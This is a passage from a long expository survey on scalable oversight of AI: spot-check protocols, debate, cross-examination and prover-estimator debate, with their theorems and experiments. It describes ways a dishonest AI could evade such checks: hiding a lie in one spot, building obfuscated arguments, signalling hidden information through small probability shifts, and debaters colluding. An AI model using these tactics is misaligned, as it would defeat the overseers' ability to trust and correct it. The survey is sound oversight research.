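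The overseer had to ask the classifier a median of about 76 questions, and the median stayed between 74 and 80 at every size. This follows from the spot-check formula, because the typical ε was about 0.31 and 0.69^77 is just below 2^(−41). That uses half of the permitted error and leaves the other half for the rest of the protocol.

Checking became faster than repeating the computation at about seven million questions. At 67 million, checking took about 1.9 milliseconds, an eighth of the time it took to repeat the computation. Producing the proof took about 60 times as long as the computation.

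The crossover point would be much lower if the oracle were a person. The researchers had calculated the classifier's answers in advance, so looking one up took less than a billionth of a second. If each answer took a person ten seconds, 80 answers would take 13 minutes and 67 million would take 21 years. Checking would then save time on any equally robust computation that needs more than about 80 answers.

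The experiment measured how much work the protocol takes. It didn't test resistance to cheating, because the prover was an ordinary program that followed the protocol honestly. The timings leave out saving and restoring the prover's state, but restoring a large AI model before every request could take a lot of computation. The researchers chose images on which the smallest computation was at least 12.5% robust, and they worked out each ε from the complete set of answers, which a real overseer wouldn't have. They also note that an overseer could estimate a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many answers directly.

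A second experiment without an oracle compared rewinding with Flock, a leading cryptographic proof system, on batches of a standard hash calculation. Rewinding made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, partly because it no longer had to commit to its proof cryptographically.

### Which real tasks are robust?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption. People make mistakes, so a result that depends on a few of their answers wouldn't mean much. This is a good reason to design robust procedures, but many existing tasks aren't robust. In Chen and colleagues' own main example, an AI writes a contract in which every passage has to be correct, and a dishonest AI could hide a bad passage with one false answer. In Guan and colleagues' example, an AI reads hundreds of pages of a company's records to determine which laws the company broke, and a single email could settle the question.

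Tasks that combine many small judgements are more promising. The average quality of 10,000 customer-service replies hardly depends on any one of them, but an overseer could estimate that average by sampling replies directly. The protocols are most useful when a simple sample can't reproduce the result and no small group of judgements decides it. For instance, an AI might judge the similarity of thousands of pairs of accident reports and conclude from these judgements that the reports fall into four groups. If the groups are far apart, a few wrong judgements wouldn't change the conclusion. Chen and colleagues say it is still an open question whether realistic oversight tasks meet the assumption.

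They suggest that redundancy could make more tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. But simple repetition doesn't help against a dishonest AI. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, one of them bad. With one judgement per clause, the overseer needs 950 random checks for a 95% chance of finding the false answer. With three people per clause, the AI has to falsify two of 3,000 answers, and the overseer needs about 2,330 checks. With 101 people per clause, the AI has to falsify 51 of 101,000, and the overseer needs about 5,800. Repetition protects against scattered human mistakes, but a dishonest AI can put all its false answers on the same clause.

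Redundancy would help only if it connected the questions, so that hiding one bad clause forced the AI to give false answers about many others. Error-correcting codes create such connections in ordinary data, but a lawyer can't judge the entries of an encoded contract. Chen and colleagues leave open how to formalise redundancy and how many tasks it could make robust.

Inconsistent answers create a problem for honest AIs too. An AI would usually predict what people would say, because asking them every question would defeat the purpose. If its predictions match people's actual answers 95% of the time, it has only a 2% chance of passing 76 spot checks without a mismatch. The overseer could allow some mismatches, as in acceptance sampling, provided an honest AI's predictions are wrong much less often than ε, the share of answers that must be wrong for a claim to be false. Allowing mismatches takes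 more checks for the same risk limit, however. The protocols avoid the issue by treating the oracle's answers as correct by definition.

All these protocols also need a written procedure that specifies which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. The protocols suit an overseer who knows how to do a task but lacks the resources to do it. Chen and colleagues list tasks that the overseer doesn't know how to do as an open problem. These probably include much of the work that people will most want AI systems more capable than themselves to do.

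## Debate between two AIs and the few points the judge must check

To confirm that an even number of 1,000 questions have the answer yes, an overseer with one untrusted AI must ask the oracle roughly a third of them, even for a modest guarantee. With two AIs that argue against each other, one question can be enough. The first AI, Alice, writes down all 1,000 answers with a running count. The second, Bob, names an entry he says is wrong, and the overseer checks it, asking the oracle if necessary. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one entry must be wrong, and Bob wins by naming it. If every entry is right, any entry he names will pass the check.

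Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems with a game of this kind:

1. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses.

Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which copies of one model compete with each other. AlphaZero learned Go this way. Nobody assigns a debater the false side. After training, users can take a debater's opening answer without holding the debate.

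In the paper's example, two debaters answer the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind, so other considerations, such as the beaches, are never discussed. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. A debate therefore follows a single line through a huge tree of possible arguments. That line is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters choose their arguments well, just as a novice can learn something about which of two strong Go players is better by watching them play one game.

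The proposal depends on the hypothesis that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings.

### How a quick judge can settle very hard questions

Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Bob makes her divide the claim until the judge can check it.

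1. Alice says that there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second half.
2. She says that there is one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the second half again.
3. She says that there is one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob disputes the latter.
4. She says that 15 is prime and 16 isn't. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

If Alice's total for a range is false, her total for at least one half of that range must be false too, so dividing the claim differently doesn't help her. The judge only adds small numbers and tests one number for primality. Each round halves the range, so a claim about all the numbers up to 2^100 takes 100 rounds.

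The same halving works for any computation that uses a limited amount of memory. A machine with S bits of memory has at most 2^S different states, so it either stops within 2^S steps or repeats itself forever. Alice claims the machine outputs yes, and states what its memory contained halfway through. Bob picks the half he disputes, and Alice states the midpoint of that half. After about S rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it. Debate can therefore decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only polynomial memory. It can't decide any other problems as long as the debate has polynomial length and the judge runs in polynomial time, because a computer could work out the winner by exploring all possible debates one after another, reusing the same memory.

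Irving and colleagues prove the theorem with logical formulas. Any PSPACE problem can take the form "there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move such that…", ending in a test that the judge can carry out quickly. Alice chooses the moves and Bob chooses the replies. Without any statements from them, the judge can settle only problems that are easy to compute. One statement from Alice adds problems whose solutions are easy to check, and a reply from Bob adds claims that some solution survives every objection. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the judge can settle any PSPACE problem.

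This proof still works when the computation consults an oracle, because nobody has to look inside a step, unlike in the proof of Shamir's theorem. If the one remaining step is a question to a lawyer, the judge asks the lawyer that question, which is always about a real contract.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly. In a computation of 2^100 steps, an honest Alice has to know the state after 2^99 steps, which no real AI could work out by running the computation. Irving and colleagues call their results analogies for this reason. They take the results as a sign that the judge's limits need not restrict what debate can teach an AI, even if the AI's own limits do.

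### One gate out of a million

In cross-examination, Alice writes down the whole computation at once and Bob points to a single mistake. The method is easiest to follow on a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. In this example, three reviewers, A, B and C, vote on a proposal. A votes yes (1), while B and C vote no (0). Four gates compute whether yes has a majority. Alice falsely claims that it does.

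| Gate | Rule | True value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A or B | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | C and gate 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Gate 1 or gate 3 | 0 | 1 |

Bob points to gate 3. The judge reads Alice's value for it, which is 1, and its two inputs, which are 0 and 1. Since "0 and 1" gives 0, Alice loses. Bob would have lost if he had pointed to gate 4, because its value, though wrong, follows from the value Alice gave for gate 3. If Alice's result is false, Bob can always find a gate to point to, because the first wrong value has correct inputs and so can't follow from them.

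The judge read five bits: two for the number of the gate, one for its value and two for its inputs. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits that a judge must read from the input and the debaters' messages to decide correctly. For a circuit with s gates it is at most

log₂(s) + 3

For a circuit of 2^20 gates (about a million), the judge reads 23 bits, 20 of which are Bob's pointer. Doubling the circuit adds one bit. Another protocol can require fewer bits when the circuit has few layers. The debaters start at the final gate and take turns pointing to one of the current gate's inputs until they reach a bit of the original input. The judge reads at most one bit more than the number of layers.

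No debate protocol can reduce the number of bits the judge reads much below the logarithm of the input's length. A judge who reads one bit at a time starts at a fixed position. The first bit determines which of two positions the judge reads next, the first two bits determine which of four positions comes third, and so on. With ℓ reads, the judge can reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 positions across all possible debates. If every one of the n input bits can affect the answer, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so ℓ must be larger than log₂(n). For a million-bit input, the judge needs at least 20 reads.

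For a million-bit input, about 20 reads is only the minimum, although the paper's conclusion presents it as enough however complex the problem. If the circuit has n² gates, the formula gives 43 reads, and each further power of n adds another 20. The researchers prove that the number of reads stays within a fixed multiple of log₂(n) for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. These are the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and a polynomial-length crib sheet, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself.

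One direction of the proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own computation. Suppose an ordinary debate has a polynomial-time judge whose computation fits in a circuit of n^a gates. After the debate, Alice writes out the value of every gate in that circuit, and Bob points to one. A new judge checks that gate after reading a × log₂(n) + 3 bits. In the other direction, a judge who reads only a × log₂(n) bits can look at no more than n^a different positions across all possible debates. The debaters can therefore leave out any round the judge never looks at, and a polynomial-size table, which serves as the crib sheet, can describe everything the judge might do.

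Random choices hardly reduce how much the judge must read, although they make a matrix product quick to check. For an n-bit input, a judge who picks positions at random and may be wrong a third of the time still has to read at least log₂(n) − 3 bits, or 17 when n is a million. The reason is that two inputs can differ in one bit and have opposite answers. Suppose one debater argues as an honest debater would on the first input, and the other as an honest debater would on the second. The same transcript then fits both inputs, so the judge must read the differing bit to know which debater is right. A judge who reads too few bits will miss it for most of the positions it could be in.

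It will be hard to prove that any particular problem needs many more reads than this. By the upper bound, a problem in NP that needed log₂(n) + 6 reads would need a circuit of at least 8n gates. The best lower bound that complexity theorists have proved for a problem in NP is about 5n gates.

### Why debaters have to commit themselves

The judge can check so few points largely because Alice makes a claim about the whole computation and is then held to it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a game without such claims, in which each argument only reveals one fact. If the answer depends on N facts and each debater can reveal N of them, the true answer wins, because the honest debater can reveal everything that matters. If the answer depends on N + 1 facts, with the same limit on each debater, the judge's error can be as large as possible.

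Suppose a contract is sound only if all 1,000 of its clauses are. In this game, a debater who honestly defends the contract has to reveal every clause, while the opponent can talk about something else. If the question is whether an even number of answers are yes, the judge's confidence stays at 50% until the last answer is revealed. A dishonest debater can also keep raising plausible problems, each of which takes the honest debater a turn to rebut, until the judge runs out of patience.

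Cross-examination removes the first two difficulties. The honest debater says that all 1,000 clauses are sound and challenges the opponent to name one that isn't. Kovařík and Carey expect high-level claims and commitments to be critical for debate to succeed. They also suggest a warning sign that can be detected without knowing the right answer. If swapping the order in which the debaters speak changes the outcome a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

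### What the count of bits leaves out

The judge needs only 23 reads because Alice writes out a million gate values and Bob checks them, work that debate query complexity doesn't count. It also assumes that the judge already knows how the circuit is wired and that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic bound still holds when the debaters' power is limited.

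Making a judgement can also take far more work than reading a bit. Bob's 20-bit pointer is an address that a computer can follow automatically, and the gate is a rule such as "and". If the disputed step is "Does this clause protect the client?", the answer is still one bit, but a lawyer may need a day to give it. The researchers list the effect of such questions on the judge's budget as another open problem.

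Irving and colleagues worried that people might not be able to judge even a very small step. They imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says a lemma on page 1,729 contains the first mistake, and the debate narrows this down to one inference, full of words the judge doesn't know. The judge may still be able to see that the conclusion follows from the premises, and Alice can't then switch to another lemma, because she said this mistake was the first. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy and said only experiments could show whether it works.

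### Debaters with realistic computing power

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues replaced the all-powerful debaters with ones that real AI systems might resemble. Their method, doubly-efficient debate, covers any computation of T steps, including steps that ask a person a question. An honest debater needs only about T × log T steps, hardly more than doing the computation without a debate. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. Both guarantees hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

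The protocol is again cross-examination. An AI has drafted a contract with 1,000 clauses, one of them bad. Alice writes an argument that every clause is sound. Bob names the bad clause, and a lawyer reads that clause and whatever Alice's argument for it relies on. With a single AI, the overseer had to check 950 clauses at random for a 95% chance of finding the bad one. With debate, one check is enough, provided Bob is honest and finds the clause.

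In the formal version, the judge and both debaters can also question copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. With language models, this only requires leaving the earlier messages out of the model's context. A debater that lies then has to keep its story consistent without knowing what the other copies have said. Without these copies, the halving protocol still works, but the judge's time grows with the amount of memory the computation uses.

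Human raters answer the judge's questions during training, but no person takes part once the system is in use. The system then accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects, so the user depends entirely on Bob's ability and willingness to find mistakes.

The method also covers plans. A researcher might ask whether caffeine helps students learn, and leave it to Alice to design the study. Alice proposes a method, justifies each step and carries it out, and Bob can challenge any part of this. The method guarantees that Alice can defend a good plan efficiently if she has one, but not that she will find one.

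T is the length of the argument once the debaters have written it out in steps that a person could judge. For a contract, this may be a few thousand steps. But an AI may reach a conclusion through patterns it absorbed from enormous amounts of training data, and an argument that spelled out the evidence for those patterns might be as long as the data. Both debaters would have to work through all of it, even though the judge reads only one step. The authors accept that very powerful systems may do computations that can't be written out at a manageable length in a form people can check. Debates that divide such a computation without writing it all out can be vulnerable to obfuscated arguments.

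### When people give different answers

In the debates described so far, the same question always gets the same answer. Real raters disagree, and in the 2018 halving protocol, a dishonest debater can exploit randomness. If a computation involves chance, Alice can choose the outcome of each step so that every step looks plausible but the final result would almost never happen.

The 2023 protocol takes this choice away from her. Alice states the probability that a rater would say yes, for example 75% for "Does this caffeine study have a clear methodological flaw?" Each debater names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, and the recorded answer is yes if the result is at most 0.75. If either debater picks at random, the result is random, so neither can steer it. Bob can stop the debate by disputing the 75%. The judge then asks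 many raters the question, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her figure.

This works only if small errors in the probabilities don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. The theorem requires a number K such that changing each answer's probability by at most some amount changes the final verdict's probability by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the judge saves work only if K is well below the square root of T.

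A majority vote of 1,000 raters illustrates the condition. If each rater is 65% likely to say yes, the outcome is hardly in doubt and K is about 5. If the vote is nearly tied, K is about 25, so K² is over 600 and debate saves little compared with asking all 1,000 raters. As with the protocols for a single AI, human judgement needs little checking when the result isn't close.

Even for K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers to the disputed question. That number doesn't depend on T, but the proof isn't optimized to make it small, and a tighter analysis could probably reduce it a great deal. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. A single run is also weak evidence, because the judge is only guaranteed to accept a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time. Getting the risk of a wrong majority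 verdict below 1% could take about 130 runs.

### Does one side argue for the truth?

The debate theorems guarantee that an honest Alice wins against any Bob if the claim is true, and that an honest Bob wins against any Alice if it is false. They give no protection when the claim is false and Bob lets it pass.

Chen and colleagues call it particularly concerning that debate assumes a truthful debater. Guan and colleagues object that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the models can be trusted. Both groups' single-AI methods avoid this assumption, but most of them work only for robust computations. Guan and colleagues also describe the earlier single-AI methods as requiring substantially more work from the overseer than debate.

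Supporters reply that nobody has to find an honest AI, because the game rewards honesty. In doubly-efficient debate, the debater defending the right answer always has a strategy that wins more than half the time, so training a model to win should also train it to tell the truth. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. Its designers expect this to make training more stable than under an earlier protocol, where Bob's winning strategy could depend in complicated ways on Alice's.

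This is a good answer to the objection that debate presupposes a trustworthy model, but it assumes that training finds the winning strategy and keeps it. Irving and colleagues describe how training could fail to keep it. Two debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and one goes back to lying and wins for a while. The answer also assumes that the debaters want to win. A capable debater might hack the system so that both sides win every time, and two copies of a model that cared more about some other goal could agree to let a false claim through. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which they think would make deliberate lies easy to notice, though not necessarily easy to refute.

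The remaining risk depends on how often Bob fails. If he misses 5% of Alice's false claims, the overseer accepts at least those 5%, even with a perfect judge. Repeating the debate with the same Bob may not help, because he may miss the same flaws again. An overseer could estimate Bob's failure rate by planting errors in Alice's arguments. If Bob exposed all of 299 errors planted at random, the overseer could be 95% confident that his failure rate on errors of that kind is below 1%. Errors that a dishonest Alice chose herself could be much harder to find.

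*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that a debater usually has many ways to win with true statements, and can choose the ones that serve a hidden aim. In the protocol for variable human answers, Alice's probabilities only have to be approximately right. She can push each one slightly up or down to convey information unrelated to the question, and the total information she conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds without affecting the verdict. The paper suggests that Bob look for persistent deviations over several rounds. This requires more work from the judge, and it limits this kind of signalling but doesn't rule it out.

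### Debaters of unequal strength

If Alice is much more capable than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he can't refute. Chen and colleagues list equal ability among the assumptions that may be unrealistic. Irving and colleagues consider equal ability easy to arrange, because both debaters can be copies of the same model. But copies probably share blind spots, so Bob is likely to overlook Alice's sincere mistakes. A different model might catch them, but using one would make the two sides less equal.

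Identical debaters can still have unequal chances of winning if speaking first or last is an advantage, which is easy to measure. To correct for this, the debaters can make their statements simultaneously, or they can debate each question twice with the order reversed, although debating twice doubles the judge's reading.

Doubly-efficient debate requires much less than equal ability between the debaters. Since an honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, Bob only has to follow Alice's written argument and predict how people would judge each step. The second requirement is strong, because the theorem assumes the debaters can consult human judgement at will. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overestimate real models, and they leave open whether approximately correct predictions would be enough.

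When an argument is too long to write out in full, the truth may not win even if the debaters are equally capable. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), it is still unclear whether debate works when the debaters' computing power is limited. Bob may be as capable as Alice and know that her argument is wrong, but still be unable to locate the error.

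## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A calculation can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. If 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 must be a product of smaller numbers, but the calculation doesn't reveal that they are 7 and 13. A computer can test a number hundreds of digits long almost instantly by a similar method. Finding the factors of such a number can be so hard that RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to do it.

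Suppose Alice claims that one of these huge numbers, N, is prime. Both debaters have run the test, so both know she is wrong. N must therefore have a factor no larger than its square root. Alice divides the numbers up to the square root into ten intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. At least one of her ten statements is false, and Bob has to pick out a false one. He has no way to narrow down a factor, so he guesses. Alice divides the interval he picks into ten smaller ones, and he guesses again. If only one factor lies in the whole range, the chance that Bob's interval still contains it after six rounds is one in a million. Otherwise he ends up disputing a true statement and loses.

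This is an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can feasibly locate it. Alice doesn't have to be more capable than Bob. Letting Bob inspect her internal activations wouldn't help, because she doesn't know where the factor is.

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano pointed out in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can also claim that an honest argument has a flaw they can't locate. If Bob proves that the primality test works, Alice can reply that his proof has a mistake but she can't find it. The judge then sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists there is a flaw but can't point to it. Checking a few steps hardly helps. If a dishonest argument has one false step in a thousand, finding that a random step is sound multiplies the odds that the argument is honest by only 1.001.

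Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat a real debate. Bob could explain that mistakes in such a proof are much easier to find than factors, so Alice's failure to find a mistake is evidence against her. They were more worried by arguments they saw in experiments with people.

### Debates about physics

The experiments grew out of work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the work's aim as getting correct answers from experts when the evaluators aren't experts. People played the debaters and the judge, and the debaters argued about physics problems, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. To become a judge, a recruit had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

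Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. When debaters dodged questions, they introduced a fixed format of claims and objections. When a debater made vague statements and reinterpreted them later, they let the opponent question that debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. But the researchers found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics problem they had studied. The early steps gave no clue to which half of the argument contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than checking every statement.

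Honest arguments looked much the same. Two of them already had about 30 statements each when the debaters had written out less than half of the argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement to side with the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

Formal logic provides a simple recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false. She then asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Together they imply F, and exactly one of them is false, but she doesn't know which. When Bob challenges a statement X, she picks another uncertain statement, B, and asserts "if B, then X" and "if 'if B, then X' is true, then X". If X is false, exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. If every statement is split in two each round, ten rounds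 produce 1,024 statements, only one of which is false. In ordinary language, Alice can do the same by choosing a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can trust a large argument only if checking steps at random would expose a flaw. This requires the argument to be short enough to search, or to stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong. They believe that many important decisions aren't supported by such an argument. An expert's long experience can justify being 90% sure of something, even if the expert can't break the reasons into steps that a layperson could check. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out the whole argument, but this doesn't help when the argument is too long to write.

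### Betting on where the estimates are wrong

In prover–estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He states how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, and she has to find a mistake in his estimates. The July 2026 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses these rules:

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. The protocol draws a random answer using Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches hers.
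2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's estimates, and a rule agreed in advance turns it into an answer to the claim. If Bob's new estimates contradict his old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains on average. If they contradict it in the other direction, she loses.
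5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
6. Once a subclaim is simple enough, the human judge decides whether it is true. Alice gains or loses in proportion to the gap between the verdict and Bob's probability.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

In the debate about N, Bob puts the chance that N is prime at zero. He says that one of the ten intervals contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. By his estimate, each of Alice's ten statements therefore has a 90% chance of being true, but there is no chance that all ten are. These estimates are consistent with his first one, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. Whichever interval she picks, Bob gives each of its ten parts a 1% chance of containing a factor, and so on.

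Suppose the judge can check an interval after six rounds. Bob says there is a 99.9999% chance that it contains no factor. If Alice bets that this probability is too low, she wins a millionth of a point almost every time and loses nearly a whole point once in a million. Her average gain is zero unless she knows where the factor is, in which case her argument isn't obfuscated.

If Alice is honest and Bob lies, Bob has to hide his lie in the subclaims, and how well he can do so depends on the argument's stability. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. A larger ρ means a more fragile argument. Suppose ρ = 4 and Bob gives a true claim a probability of zero. He must then be wrong by at least 25 percentage points on some subclaim, or his estimates will be inconsistent. Alice knows the right answers,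 so she picks that subclaim for the next round. Bob's error can shrink by at most a factor of four each round, so after five rounds it is still at least 1 in 1,024 when the judge decides.

A conclusion that requires 99 subclaims to be true has a ρ of 99. Bob can then be wrong by about one percentage point on each subclaim, and after five rounds his error may be as small as one in 9.5 billion.

The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so that Bob can't gain by lying early and telling the truth later. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, lying outright saves him 1/4,096 of a point at the start, but he loses at least 1/1,024 of a point later.

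The guarantees for a debate of d rounds are:

- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, her expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If each condition fails on at most a share γ of questions, this holds for all but a share 2γ of them.
- **Soundness.** Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average reward to the share of questions she answers correctly, divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small amount η. He can make η smaller by computing more. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

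With ρ = 4 and five rounds, Alice earns at least 1/4,096 of a point on average if she is always right, and at most half of that plus η if she is right half the time. Training therefore rewards honesty, but the reward is tiny and shrinks by a factor of four with each extra round.

### The estimator's work

The Bob in the soundness theorem needs a program of size

O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²)

where n is the length of the question, and each step of the program may consult Alice's own strategy. The exponential factor comes from estimating every combination of answers. For ten subclaims it is about a billion. For 99 subclaims it has 90 digits, so the method is feasible only if Alice splits each claim into a few parts.

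Bob also has to make η much smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), or it will outweigh the reward for honesty. His work therefore grows by a factor of about ρ² with each extra round, while the full tree of subclaims grows by a factor of q. The theorem guarantees less work than searching the whole tree only if q is larger than ρ² and the tree is very deep. With ρ = 4, that means at least 17 subclaims per round, which makes the exponential factor about two quadrillion. A cleverer Bob might need much less work, since the formula is only an upper limit.

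The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't give a practical way to find him. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, notes that the proof relies on an exponential-time algorithm and suggests this is probably unavoidable in general. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a good enough estimator.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train two copies of a small Llama model, a prover and an estimator, to debate answers to questions about long passages, with larger language models as the judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed from the original model. Two larger Llama models did no better. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way training works, but they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts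 as likely causes. The prover's subclaims also often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou didn't test obfuscated arguments, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether prover-estimator debate can defeat them.

### Errors that occur together

The first version of the protocol, from 2025, defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake and became co-authors of the July 2026 version. The old definition limited Bob's errors in conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to the earlier ones. The new definition limits his errors in marginal probabilities, meaning the overall chance that each subclaim is true.

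The difference matters when Bob's errors occur together. Suppose 99 papers all support a claim, and a majority is enough to establish it. Bob says there is a 10% chance that all 99 papers are wrong and a 90% chance that all are right. His probability for each paper is only ten points too low, but he has also lowered the probability of the conclusion by ten points. The old definition did not cover this strategy, because it allowed only errors that stay small whatever the earlier answers are, and Bob is certain that the second paper is wrong if the first one is. Ten-point errors of the kind it allowed would almost never overturn a majority of 99 papers, so the old definition made the argument look far more stable than it was.

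The 2025 theorem assumed that ρ was 1/2, so that errors would shrink as they propagated to the conclusion. Under the corrected definition, ρ is at least 1 for any conclusion that depends on its subclaims, because Bob can always make his errors coincide.

The correction also weakens a proposed source of stability. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) reported that a stable version of an argument exists if enough independent evidence supports each human judgement in it. Suppose a conclusion needs 99 subclaims, and a majority of many pieces of evidence decides each one. As in the single-AI protocols, repetition doesn't stop a dishonest Alice from putting all her lies in one place, and she only has to misstate about half the evidence for one subclaim. Under the corrected definition, ρ is therefore about 198, twice what it would be with one piece of evidence for each subclaim.

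### Choosing what to check at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Lijie Chen and Brown-Cohen, 2026) replaces Bob's estimates with a random choice. In its main example, an AI has written a social science paper and claims that one of the paper's statistical assumptions is justified. The judge would accept the claim if most of the correct papers in the field supported it.

Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the assumption. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 really do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has slightly more than a 1 in 4 chance of catching a false claim. Sixteen random checks would raise that chance to 99%. But if Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false claim could overturn the majority. One random check then has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding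 it, and Bob has to check all 50 papers to be sure.

The protocol makes Alice lose if her argument is too fragile:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. Her answers have to imply her conclusion.
2. Bob calculates how fragile the argument is. If the result exceeds a limit set in advance, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
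4. After d rounds, the human judge answers the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches.

Fractional block sensitivity measures fragility. A block is any set of Alice's answers that would change the conclusion if all were reversed. Bob gives each answer a weight so that every block has a total weight of at least 1 and the sum of all the weights is as small as possible. That sum is the fractional block sensitivity. In the example with 66 papers, every block contains at least 17 of them, so he gives each a weight of 1/17, and the sum is 66/17, or about 4. With 50 supporting papers, each is a block by itself, so each needs a weight of 1 and the sum is 50.

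Bob then picks each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form a block with a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. This ρ is the same number as in prover–estimator debate, because the largest effect Bob's errors could have on the conclusion and the smallest total weight are two solutions of one optimisation problem. The ε-robustness of the single-AI protocols is a special case in which ρ is at most about 1/ε.

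In each round, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of continuing to follow a lie, so he catches it in one run of d rounds with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The table shows the result for five rounds with 99 subclaims at each step.

| Alice's argument in each round | ρ | Guaranteed chance that one run catches a lie | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 2 | 1 in 32 | about 150 |
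| 66 of 99 support it, and a majority is enough | 4 | 1 in 1,024 | about 4,700 |
| 50 of 99 support it, and a majority is enough | 50 | 1 in 310 million | about 1.4 billion |
| All 99 subclaims have to be true | 99 | 1 in 9.5 billion | about 44 billion |

The full tree has 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, final subclaims. With ρ = 4, Bob needs about 4,700 runs, but if every subclaim has to be true, reading the whole tree once takes less work than sampling from it.

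Bob needs only Alice's answers and the agreed rule for combining them. He doesn't have to know which answers are false, so an ordinary program could take his place. This is a major advantage over prover–estimator debate, where Irving says that Bob has to know what Alice knows and that the guarantee may fail if she is a stronger model. The new guarantee also covers each question separately, while prover–estimator debate limits only Alice's average reward.

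### Who bears the cost

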